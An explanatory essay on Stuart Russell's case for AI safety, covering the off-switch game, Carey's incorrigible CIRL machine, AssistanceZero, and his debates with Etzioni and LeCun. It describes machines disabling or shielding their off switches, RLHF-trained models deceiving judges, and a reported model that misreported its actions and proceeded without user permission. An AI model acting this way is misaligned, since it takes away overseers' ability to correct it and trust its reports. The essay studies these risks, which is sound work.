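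Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the person never makes a mistake, the options are worth:

- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to the person: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is better by 3 because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. They compare this to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

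Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the person gets it wrong, whether by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is now worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2, so the robot does better to disable its switch.

The limit on *e* falls as the robot grows more confident. If the robot gives the action a 0.99 chance of being good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the limit always equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so the robot defers only to someone it considers more reliable than itself.

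Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by deferring instead of taking its best alternative. E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, so the first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person is discerning. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the value that would be lost if the person overruled it at random.

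Deferring to a human is not always desirable. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. A big red off switch would be irresponsible there, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve the problem either. In the paper's simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence warranted deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. The model also covers only a single decision in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide.

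### When the machine's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right sort of uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, showed what can happen when it doesn't. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. The machine is properly uncertain about θ, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A faulty machine values the risky route at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky route whatever its estimate of θ and whatever people tell it. In 5 per cent of all cases the fault is present and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average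 result. The other 95 per cent of cases can add back at most 1.9, so the average is negative.

Giving the person a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. The machine is uncertain about the wrong thing, since it treats the sign of its formula as certainly correct.

Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the command, the average result rises to 0.9. But the machine still takes a route on which nobody can give the command if it can find one. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if doing so slightly increases it.

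One proposal from Russell's own group has the machine obey at first while it checks how well its model predicts people's instructions, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey answers that the check may have the same fault as the model. If the machine cannot tell two different actions apart, it will seem to predict people perfectly and still choose the wrong action.

Carey's objection is strong because an off switch is meant to work when everything else has failed. If it works only when the designers have got the machine's prior and reward model right, it protects people in the cases where they need it least. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accepts that badly specified uncertainty can leave a machine incorrigible. Carey does not reject the approach, but he recommends a small shutdown module that programmers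 can verify and that the rest of the machine has no incentive to remove. He thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

### When the machine has finished learning

Another objection is that, even if the model is sound, a machine that learns well will gradually lose its reason to obey. In the off-switch game, a more confident robot tolerates less human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves prove that, in the extreme case, a robot that is certain what an action is worth defers only to a perfectly rational person.

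A natural reply is that this is harmless if the machine has learned exactly what a person wants and does it, because it then needs no supervision. But the person may still know something about the world that the machine does not, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, which is a separate reason for the machine to defer. Russell also maintains that a machine can never be completely sure what people want, since they may not know themselves.

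This reply works when the machine's confidence is justified, but Carey's faulty machine was confident and wrong, and a machine has no internal way to distinguish the two cases. The reply therefore depends on whether designers can give the machine a range of hypotheses wide enough to include the truth. Carey doubts they can, because reasoning over every possible world and set of values would take far too much computation, and any shortcut could leave something out.

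Learning from behaviour can also leave a machine unsure what someone wants, even when that person makes no mistakes. Suppose one guest prefers tea and always chooses it, while another likes tea and coffee equally and chooses tea half the time. A machine that thought either kind of guest equally likely, and then saw someone choose tea, could be only two-thirds sure that this guest preferred tea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this result and connects the "inference ceiling" with incorrigibility. In its solution, which develops the idea behind the paperclip example, people choose actions that teach the machine, and the machine interprets them as teaching.

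### People who err and disagree

Russell acknowledges that people are hard to learn from. His slides in *Provably Beneficial AI* describe humans as nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, limited in computing power and different from one another. He lists these traits under "reasons for working hard", after his reasons for optimism, which include the vast record of what people have done and what others thought of it.

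Irrationality makes it hard for a machine to infer what people want from their behaviour, because behaviour also reflects how well they pursue it. If a man says he wants to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette, he may value smoking more than he admits, or he may be failing to do what he wants. Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of how people go wrong, and if that theory is mistaken, more observation may only increase the machine's confidence in a false conclusion.

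Researchers have made some progress in reducing the computation that assistance games require. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human already knows θ to make these games exponentially easier to solve. The method, which Russell helped to develop, also works without assuming that the human is rational, but it does not identify which kind of irrationality the human has.

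A separate problem is that people disagree, and the original game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version in which the robot serves a group with competing objectives, but leave it for later. Any such version needs a rule for combining what different people want, and a machine can't get that rule by watching them more closely. When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about disagreement in 2015, he called it "an intrinsic problem". He suggested that machines might do nothing where values conflict, but said this could be difficult. A machine that avoided every conflict would be of little use, since most decisions that affect many people are better for some than for others.

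### AssistanceZero

Until recently, a more practical objection was that nobody could solve an assistance game of realistic size. Earlier experiments had used about ten possible goals or fewer, often in small grid worlds where the human collected lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, used the building game Minecraft instead. A player and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and only the player sees the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

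An assistant trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, did nothing useful. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the player from acting in order to do the work itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method separates guessing the person's goal from deciding how to act on it. They started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans by simulating many sequences of moves. AlphaZero needs the rules and the score to do this, but an assistant isn't given what the person will do next or what the person wants. They therefore trained a neural network to predict both and used the predictions in the simulations.

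The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. The team tried eight models of human behaviour, based partly on recordings of five people building houses. Two of the eight assumed that people act more or less rationally, an assumption critics had already attacked in theory. These two models built houses much faster than real players, predicted real players' actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real people with some planning.

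Laidlaw and colleagues compared the finished assistant with two others they had trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language model training. The pretrained assistant learned to predict what players do. The fine-tuned one then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Sixteen people also built houses alone and with help from a human expert, AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant.

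| Helper | Actions by a simulated player | Share of the house the helper built | Rating by real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none | not applicable |
| Pretrained assistant | 240 | 2.3% | not rated |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

The real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it had built walls too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. This is the kind of deference Russell's theory predicts, on a small scale. The experiment measured helpfulness, but it did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off when it was confident and mistaken.

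### How it compares with training language models

Companies usually train a language model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or some variant. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second system learns to predict their judgments, and the model is trained to produce answers that score well. Laidlaw and colleagues see two drawbacks. The model is rewarded for pleasing the judges, so it can score well by deceiving them. The judges also usually assess one reply at a time, which gives the model little incentive to express uncertainty or ask a question that would help later in the conversation.

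In an assistance game the reward depends on what the person actually wanted, so a successful deception earns no reward. But the Minecraft experiment did not include RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF is hard to apply in Minecraft because more than half of an assistant's actions are movement, and a judge could hardly say whether a step to the left was better than a step up. Their results therefore show an advantage over imitation, but not how assistance games compare with RLHF.

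They only sketch how to train a language model this way. Each message would count as an action, one model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden task could be to write code that passes a set of tests. An assistant trained this way would have good reason to ask what the user meant. But someone would still have to write the tasks and build the judge, and a powerful assistant could exploit mistakes in either. In Minecraft the correct house is known exactly, whereas Russell says people cannot specify the goals that matter most with that precision.

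### Why he regrets the word "alignment"

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

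According to InternetUA, Russell told The Information that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to believe that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted and helped them get it, which he considered unattainable. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that designers could finish alignment once and then leave the machine to run by itself.

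Russell once wrote of intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He has mainly given up the word "aligned", because it describes a finished match between machine and human goals, while an assistance game is meant to work without one. The old phrase invites the reading he now rejects, and the headline about impossibility makes the change sound like a retreat. But even in 2015 he expected machines to miss some of what people value, and his second principle assumes that a machine starts without knowing what people want.

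GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of pressing on without permission is a fair example of what Russell wants to prevent. A machine that was properly unsure of its user's wishes would have a reason to stop and ask. Laidlaw and colleagues have shown that designers can train a machine to work under this uncertainty when building a small house in Minecraft, but they have not shown it for a language model with access to outside tools, where a user might object to far more things and those things are much harder to write down.

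## How did he present the case to AI researchers?

In February 2014, two years before he had a formal model to offer, Russell told GiveWell why he thought AI researchers paid so little attention to long-term risk. He named five obstacles:

- Some researchers did not take the subject seriously, because they associated it with science fiction and with people who lacked technical training.
- Researchers who believed deeply in AI's benefits sometimes heard a warning as an attack on the field by people afraid of technology.
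- Most were busy with problems that mattered in the near future, and distant risks would take time away from them.
- The international community was large and fragmented, and no single body set guidelines for ethics and good practice.
- Nobody had a technical framework for studying the risks. Russell considered this the main obstacle.

Russell attributed researchers' neglect of the risk to reputation, pride, time and organization. None of his five explanations was that they had considered the risk and disagreed, although the AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 had examined loss of control and judged it unlikely. Much of what he did over the next few years fit his explanations, because it gave colleagues fewer reasons not to listen.

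Russell had already told GiveWell that AI researchers who felt attacked misunderstood the trade-off. He argued that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, but that reckless deployment would lose all of them, and that society would accept the technology, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe. By this argument, even researchers who cared only about AI's success had a reason to care about safety.

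Russell also suggested that GiveWell consult Nick Bostrom, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. Within a year, Horvitz, Selman and Shanahan had joined him on the organizing committee of a conference at which Bostrom spoke.

### A private conference in Puerto Rico

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute hosted it. The physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded this non-profit the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the committee also included Peter Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for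 the conference.

The organizers admitted no journalists and forbade anyone to share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. Researchers who worried about their reputations could therefore hear the case without appearing in the press as its supporters.

About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and several of his colleagues, but also Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, who had both served on the AAAI panel. Russell had hoped to get a technical framework from a small retreat. A long weekend with so many people could not produce one, but it was a good way to find allies.

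The programme began with nearer-term, less contentious subjects. On the first morning, a lawyer spoke about AI and the law, and an economist about AI and the economy. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke about how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Russell spoke last, on "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence". The organizers scheduled discussion of the intelligence explosion for the following afternoon.

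### What he put on the slides

The slides with that title on the Institute's website are almost certainly the ones Russell used in San Juan. They have no date or venue, but the programme links to a copy of the slides for his talk.

Russell began by asking "Why are we doing AI?" and answered line by line. Researchers want to create intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and they believe that only ingenuity and physics limit what they can achieve. They also hope to understand human intelligence and to multiply its benefits. He then described how fast the field was advancing before asking the old question from his textbook, "What if we succeed?" Anyone who shared the field's aims and thought them achievable could hardly dismiss the question as science fiction.

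Next he corrected five misconceptions:

- Machines have an IQ. Russell quoted a 2014 forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that by 2025 they would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans. He expected them to develop along several narrow lines first and to become generally intelligent later.
- Machine IQ follows Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip.
- Superintelligence is just around the corner. Few AI researchers believed this, Russell said, but breakthroughs are hard to predict, and a real possibility in the medium term was reason enough to start work.
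- The danger comes from armies of robots. An internet connection would be more than enough, because people themselves change the world with words.
- Machines would have to become malevolent. The argument needs only machines that make competent decisions.

These are mostly the mistakes of journalists and enthusiasts. Russell rejected them first, which separated his argument from the talk that made the subject look unserious. He then explained value misalignment and instrumental goals, and turned to questions that researchers could work on. For example, he returned to the idea of having one machine check another's design, which would help only if checking good decisions is easier than making them. He also listed "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning, more than a year before he and his Berkeley colleagues published their model under that name.

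Towards the end, he addressed four responses he expected from the audience. The first was "It'll never happen", which he answered with the example of Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction, as he had on Edge. He added that commercial and military momentum would only grow, and that a field needs years to develop standards. The second was that it is too late to stop AI. The slides contain no written answer to it.

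Russell answered the third objection, "You can't control research", with examples from biology. In 1975 molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA, and American regulators later barred changes to human DNA that future generations would inherit. Russell used the Asilomar meeting as a model, though Horvitz and Selman had mentioned it in 2009 to explain why AI was less urgent.

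This answer fits poorly with his reply on Edge two months earlier, when he called regulating basic AI research infeasible. His examples are also weaker than he needed, because few companies stood to make a fortune from altering human embryos, whereas Russell had just told the same audience that small improvements in AI could be worth billions.

The fourth response was "You're just Luddites!!" Russell answered that he wanted AI research to continue. He repeated his comparison from Edge, that safety should be part of AI as containment is part of fusion. He insisted that this was common sense and did not belong under a separate heading of AI ethics.

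The comparison with fusion suited researchers who felt accused, since nobody thinks a physicist who works on containment is against fusion. But it makes AI safety look easier than it is. In a typical experimental fusion reactor, plasma that escapes containment cools and the reaction stops, so engineers can't build a working reactor without solving containment. A company, however, can sell an AI system that does only roughly what people want. Russell replied to this point in Quanta Magazine that March, saying that one or two robots cooking the family cat would be enough to put buyers off. The risk of losing buyers gives companies a strong reason to fix the faults customers notice, but much less reason to look for faults that would appear only in far more capable machines.

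Russell closed by warning that AI researchers might be "running blindfolded" into the most important event in history. If so, he said, the field had to change how it defined itself.

### The open letter

The letter that came out of the conference was much milder. It already had more than 70 signatures when the Institute published it on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Quanta Magazine credits Russell with drafting it and signing first. The letter was based on a longer research agenda, to which two of the conference's local organizers, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, had contributed heavily.

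The signers observed that AI was making steady progress and hoped it might help end disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", and added, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and their strongest word for danger was "pitfalls". They presented their proposal as a continuation of the AAAI panel, whose members had doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems.

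A week earlier Russell had called for a fundamental change in how the field defined itself, but the letter described research on AI's benefits to society as "a significant expansion of the field". The letter was easy to sign because a researcher could support an expansion without thinking that anything was wrong with current work.

The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed it in winter 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The editor noted that many signers were AAAI Fellows, and that others called themselves artists, filmmakers or students. The Future of Life Institute now counts 11,251 signatures. The best-known AI researchers who signed were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning. Mitchell and Oren Etzioni also signed.

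Press coverage gave some readers a different impression of the letter. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described it in the subheading as addressing fears of AI "developing beyond human control". The Institute's own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), kept to the letter's mild wording.

The signatures are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers feared a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and LeCun both signed, and LeCun later argued against Russell in public. The signers demonstrably shared the view that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely. That was enough to address the first of Russell's five obstacles, because it was harder to call such research unserious once the president of AAAI and the founders of DeepMind had publicly asked for more of it.

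### A research agenda and money to pursue it

The longer agenda appeared in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The short-term part covers jobs, law and ethics, and then sets out four kinds of computer science research:

- Verification asks whether the designers built the system right.
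- Validity asks whether they built the right system.
- Security is about keeping unauthorized people from manipulating it.
- Control asks whether people can still fix a system that turns out to be wrong.

The long-term part uses the same four headings. Under "control", for example, the short-term problem is how a self-driving car should hand the wheel back to its driver, and the long-term problem is how to correct a machine that has a reason to avoid correction. A specialist could start with a familiar problem and follow it as far towards superhuman AI as seemed worthwhile. This helped with the obstacle of time, because some of the research would be useful whatever happened in the long run.

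The section on validity also brings the Midas problem into ordinary software engineering. Proofs about a system usually take this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ is a set of assumptions about the world and ψ is a set of requirements. Even if such a proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ leaves out something people care about. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can easily rule out the second problem, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. This is an important limit on what Russell means by provably beneficial AI.

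They justify the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely. By the same logic, a modest investment in safety research is justified as long as the chance that AI will surpass people is non-negligible.

Research differs from insurance in one respect, because an insurer promises to pay and a research project may find nothing. The fuller condition is

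p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of the risk that the research would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the research. If *L* is human extinction, the left side can be large even when *p* and *r* are tiny. That is why the argument works for a modest investment. It gives much less guidance on how large the investment should be, or on which research to fund, because those questions depend on *p* and *r*, and nobody had good estimates of either.

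Russell and colleagues also quote the AAAI panel, and this time they include its call for further research. They "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI".

Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference and signed the letter, donated the money for a grant programme that the Institute opened in January 2015. The programme drew about 300 applications requesting $100 million in total, according to *AI Risk Why and How*, slides by Krakovna, one of the Institute's founders. That July the Institute chose 37 teams. Dietterich received a grant to study how systems can detect anomalies, Benya Fallenstein of MIRI received one for work on superintelligence, and Russell received one for "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning".

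Researchers apply for grants for many reasons, so the 300 applications do not show that 300 research groups were worried. But the money paid for some of the time that Russell's colleagues had been reluctant to spend. Musk did not wait for a technical framework before funding the work, unlike the government funders Russell had described to GiveWell.

### From Cambridge to Asilomar

In March 2015 Russell lectured to a full room at the American Physical Society's meeting in San Antonio, and in May he gave a public lecture in Cambridge. In its abstract, which Krakovna reproduces, he cited warnings by Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, said that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed them, and promised to argue that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required".

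This was stronger than the open letter but close to what he had told AI researchers in private in January, so he was evidently not softening his message for colleagues. The letter was mild because other people had to sign it.

The Institute held another conference in 2017, at Asilomar, and Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* are probably from it. They have no date or venue, but the Institute hosts them and they mention the research centre he founded in 2016. In them, Russell expanded the four expected responses to ten "reasons not to pay attention" and gave shorter, sharper answers. He answered the claim that it was too soon to worry by asking when people should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. He answered the fear that talk of risk would hurt funding by pointing to nuclear power and tobacco, industries that had not benefited from playing down their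 dangers.

After the last of these, he showed a slide that read "OK, I give in! Now what?" In San Juan he had offered mainly open questions at this point, but now he had the three principles, the off-switch theorem and a list of practical projects, such as an intelligent personal assistant and simulated environments in which an AI could cause simulated disasters. These were his answer to the lack of a technical framework, which he had called the main obstacle. He also had a new comparison to go with fusion, noting that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and doesn't need to add that the bridges don't fall down.

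### Lectures to the main AI societies

In February 2020 Russell gave a lecture called "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" at AAAI's annual conference in New York. The title was much less cautious than the letter. Russell later discussed the lecture with Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, a non-profit that works on ethics in international affairs. By then he was asking researchers to abandon the standard model altogether, and he explained this request with an example from their daily work.

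A program that labels photographs usually learns to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Some are worse than others, as Google learned when its software labelled a person as a gorilla. People use about 20,000 visual categories, so there are some 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has ever written down how bad each mistake is. Russell wanted programs to represent their uncertainty about this.

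Suppose such a program gives a photograph a 99% chance of showing an animal and a 1% chance of showing a person. If every mistake carries a loss of 1, the label "animal" has an expected loss of 0.01, so the program applies it. If the program instead gives equal odds to a loss of 1 and a loss of 1,000 for calling a person an animal, the expected loss rises to 0.01 × 500.5, or about 5. Unless leaving the photograph unlabelled carries a greater loss than that, the program does better to decline, or to ask someone how bad the mistake would be.

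The example shows that Russell's criticism applied to ordinary machine learning, whatever a listener thought about superhuman AI. He admitted to Woodson that such algorithms did not yet exist, and that researchers could reasonably keep using the old kind until they did. He was less generous to critics, saying he had "not heard any pushback that holds together". Yet Ryan Carey published a coherent objection to the remedy in 2017.

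Russell was still using the title in 2023. Underline's page on him lists a plenary talk of the same name at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and the abstract of a 2023 talk, in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), repeats the Cambridge call for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". But the authorities he cited had changed. In 2015 he had named Hawking, Musk and Gates. An abstract in UCSB's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* (2021) names Musk and Hawking, and the 2023 abstract names only Alan Turing. Turing was a better choice for this audience, because nobody could call him an outsider to computer science.

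He mentioned safety more briefly at IJCAI's 2022 conference, where he received its award for research excellence. IJCAI (2022) gave him the award for his work on logic, probability and bounded rationality. According to his abstract, most of his lecture covered recent progress and the need for structured, symbolic representations of knowledge, and he then argued for revising the standard model as part of a broader research agenda. AAAI (2025) later gave him a prize for his safety work, which he marked with an invited talk in Philadelphia, "Can AI Benefit Humanity?"

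Machine learning researchers also heard about safety from younger colleagues. In 2016, Russell's coauthor Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four others organized a workshop with 29 papers on AI safety at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's largest conferences. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* explains that such workshops give researchers somewhere to publish, which makes it easier to justify the time they spend on safety.

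### What he told safety researchers

By July 2024, AI safety researchers had a community of their own, and Russell warned them against treating safety as a separate job from AI research. He had told AI researchers in 2015 that safety was part of their job. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk for the research group FAR.AI, he said that safety researchers had fallen into a trap. The phrase "making AI safe", he said, suggests that someone else delivers a finished system, like an alien spaceship landing on Earth, and that safety researchers must then tame it. He called this hopeless. He wanted AI to be safe by construction, and the whole field to become more like aviation and less like "avant-garde cookery theater".

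Russell also needed a new argument for large language models, which don't fit the King Midas story very well because nobody gives them a single fixed objective for the world. They learn mainly by imitating human writing, and people write in pursuit of their own goals. Russell reasoned that the simplest way to imitate a goal-driven system may be to acquire similar goals, so a model could come to pursue human goals as its own. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. The argument is plausible but unproven, since a novelist can write convincingly as a jealous lover without being one, and a model may be able to do the same.

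Of the obstacles on his 2014 list, the fourth, fragmentation, had lasted longest. Russell told the audience at FAR.AI that safety researchers still had no global conference and no organization to speak for them, and he proposed an international association. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was founded the same year as the talk. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a webinar summary, it has 136 affiliated organizations and Russell is its interim president.

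## How did sceptical researchers answer him, and what did he reply?

Other researchers raised their own objections to Russell in public, and three of these arguments are well documented in writing. Oren Etzioni disputed the urgency of the risk in 2016. In 2019, Yann LeCun argued that machines would not protect themselves unless people built them to. Starting that year, Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would not misread its goals as badly as Russell feared.

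### Etzioni and the survey of AAAI Fellows

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He had served on the AAAI panel and signed the open letter of 2015. In 2016 he complained in *MIT Technology Review* about news coverage of long-term risk, and blamed Nick Bostrom, whose evidence about dates came from surveys of researchers. Etzioni ran a survey of his own, asking AAAI Fellows when AI would reach superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

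| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Such answers made up 92.5% of the replies, and he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

But he objected mainly to the sense of urgency. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He also thought that people who made gloomy predictions overlooked how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents.

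Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, while Bostrom had also asked about danger. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and found that Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that by this logic people should ignore climate change too.

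Dafoe and Russell were right that a forecast of when something will arrive does not show whether it will be dangerous. They were less careful with their own numbers. The 15% figure combines a bad outcome with a catastrophic one, so it does not show how many researchers feared extinction. They also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but someone who picks a range of dates is only giving a best guess, not calling the outcome inevitable.

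In his response, printed below theirs, Etzioni did not address their main point. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that "time will tell".

No Fellow in the survey expected superintelligence within ten years. That period ended in 2026, and no machine yet outdoes the best people in practically every field. But this does little to settle the disagreement, because Russell had not expected such a machine by then either. As late as 2022, he wrote in *Daedalus* that he did not mean to imply that general-purpose AI was close.

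Etzioni later offered a better test, a list of warning signs that general AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarizes them: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test. He thought it would be too late to wait for a machine to pass the full test. Language models now do well on the limited versions, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so by Etzioni's own measure general AI is a good deal closer than it was in 2016.

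### LeCun and the coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, posted a link there to "Don't Fear the Terminator", a *Scientific American* article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Francesca Rossi joined the argument in the comments. A forum post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

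Russell replied with a harsher version of his coffee robot, which now has a button that switches off the person who might switch it off. To put numbers on it, let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the person intervenes. The robot's choices are worth:

- Leave the person alone: 1 − *p*
- Press the button first: 1

Pressing is better however small *p* is, although nobody has built in a drive to dominate. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

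LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but he thought nobody able to build such a machine would be stupid enough to give it that objective. A designer would add a safeguard, such as a penalty *c* for harming a person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is greater than *p*. He compared worrying about a robot without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes. If something unforeseen went wrong, engineers would add another term, much as societies pass laws. LeCun expected this to be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. As a last resort, they could build a second machine that specialized in disabling the first.

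Zador objected that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, since they may fight back. He added that a robot powerful enough for this not to matter could find gentler solutions, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

Zador's force field also exposes a weakness in LeCun's safeguard, because the penalty *c* covers only harm to a person. A robot that shields its own switch harms nobody, so it incurs no penalty and its choice is worth 1, which is again more than 1 − *p*. Designers would have to anticipate every way of avoiding interference and add a penalty for each. This is why Russell prefers a machine that is unsure of its objective to one with a longer list of rules.

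When Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of social media that maximizes clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years before. Russell took this as proof of his point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had dealt with the side effects after they appeared.

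Russell and LeCun were both partly right. Experts do choose bad objectives, even though LeCun had called doing so "unbelievably stupid", and they can replace a bad objective while they still control the system. Bengio, who tried to mediate, added that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and there is less time to correct it.

By the end, LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

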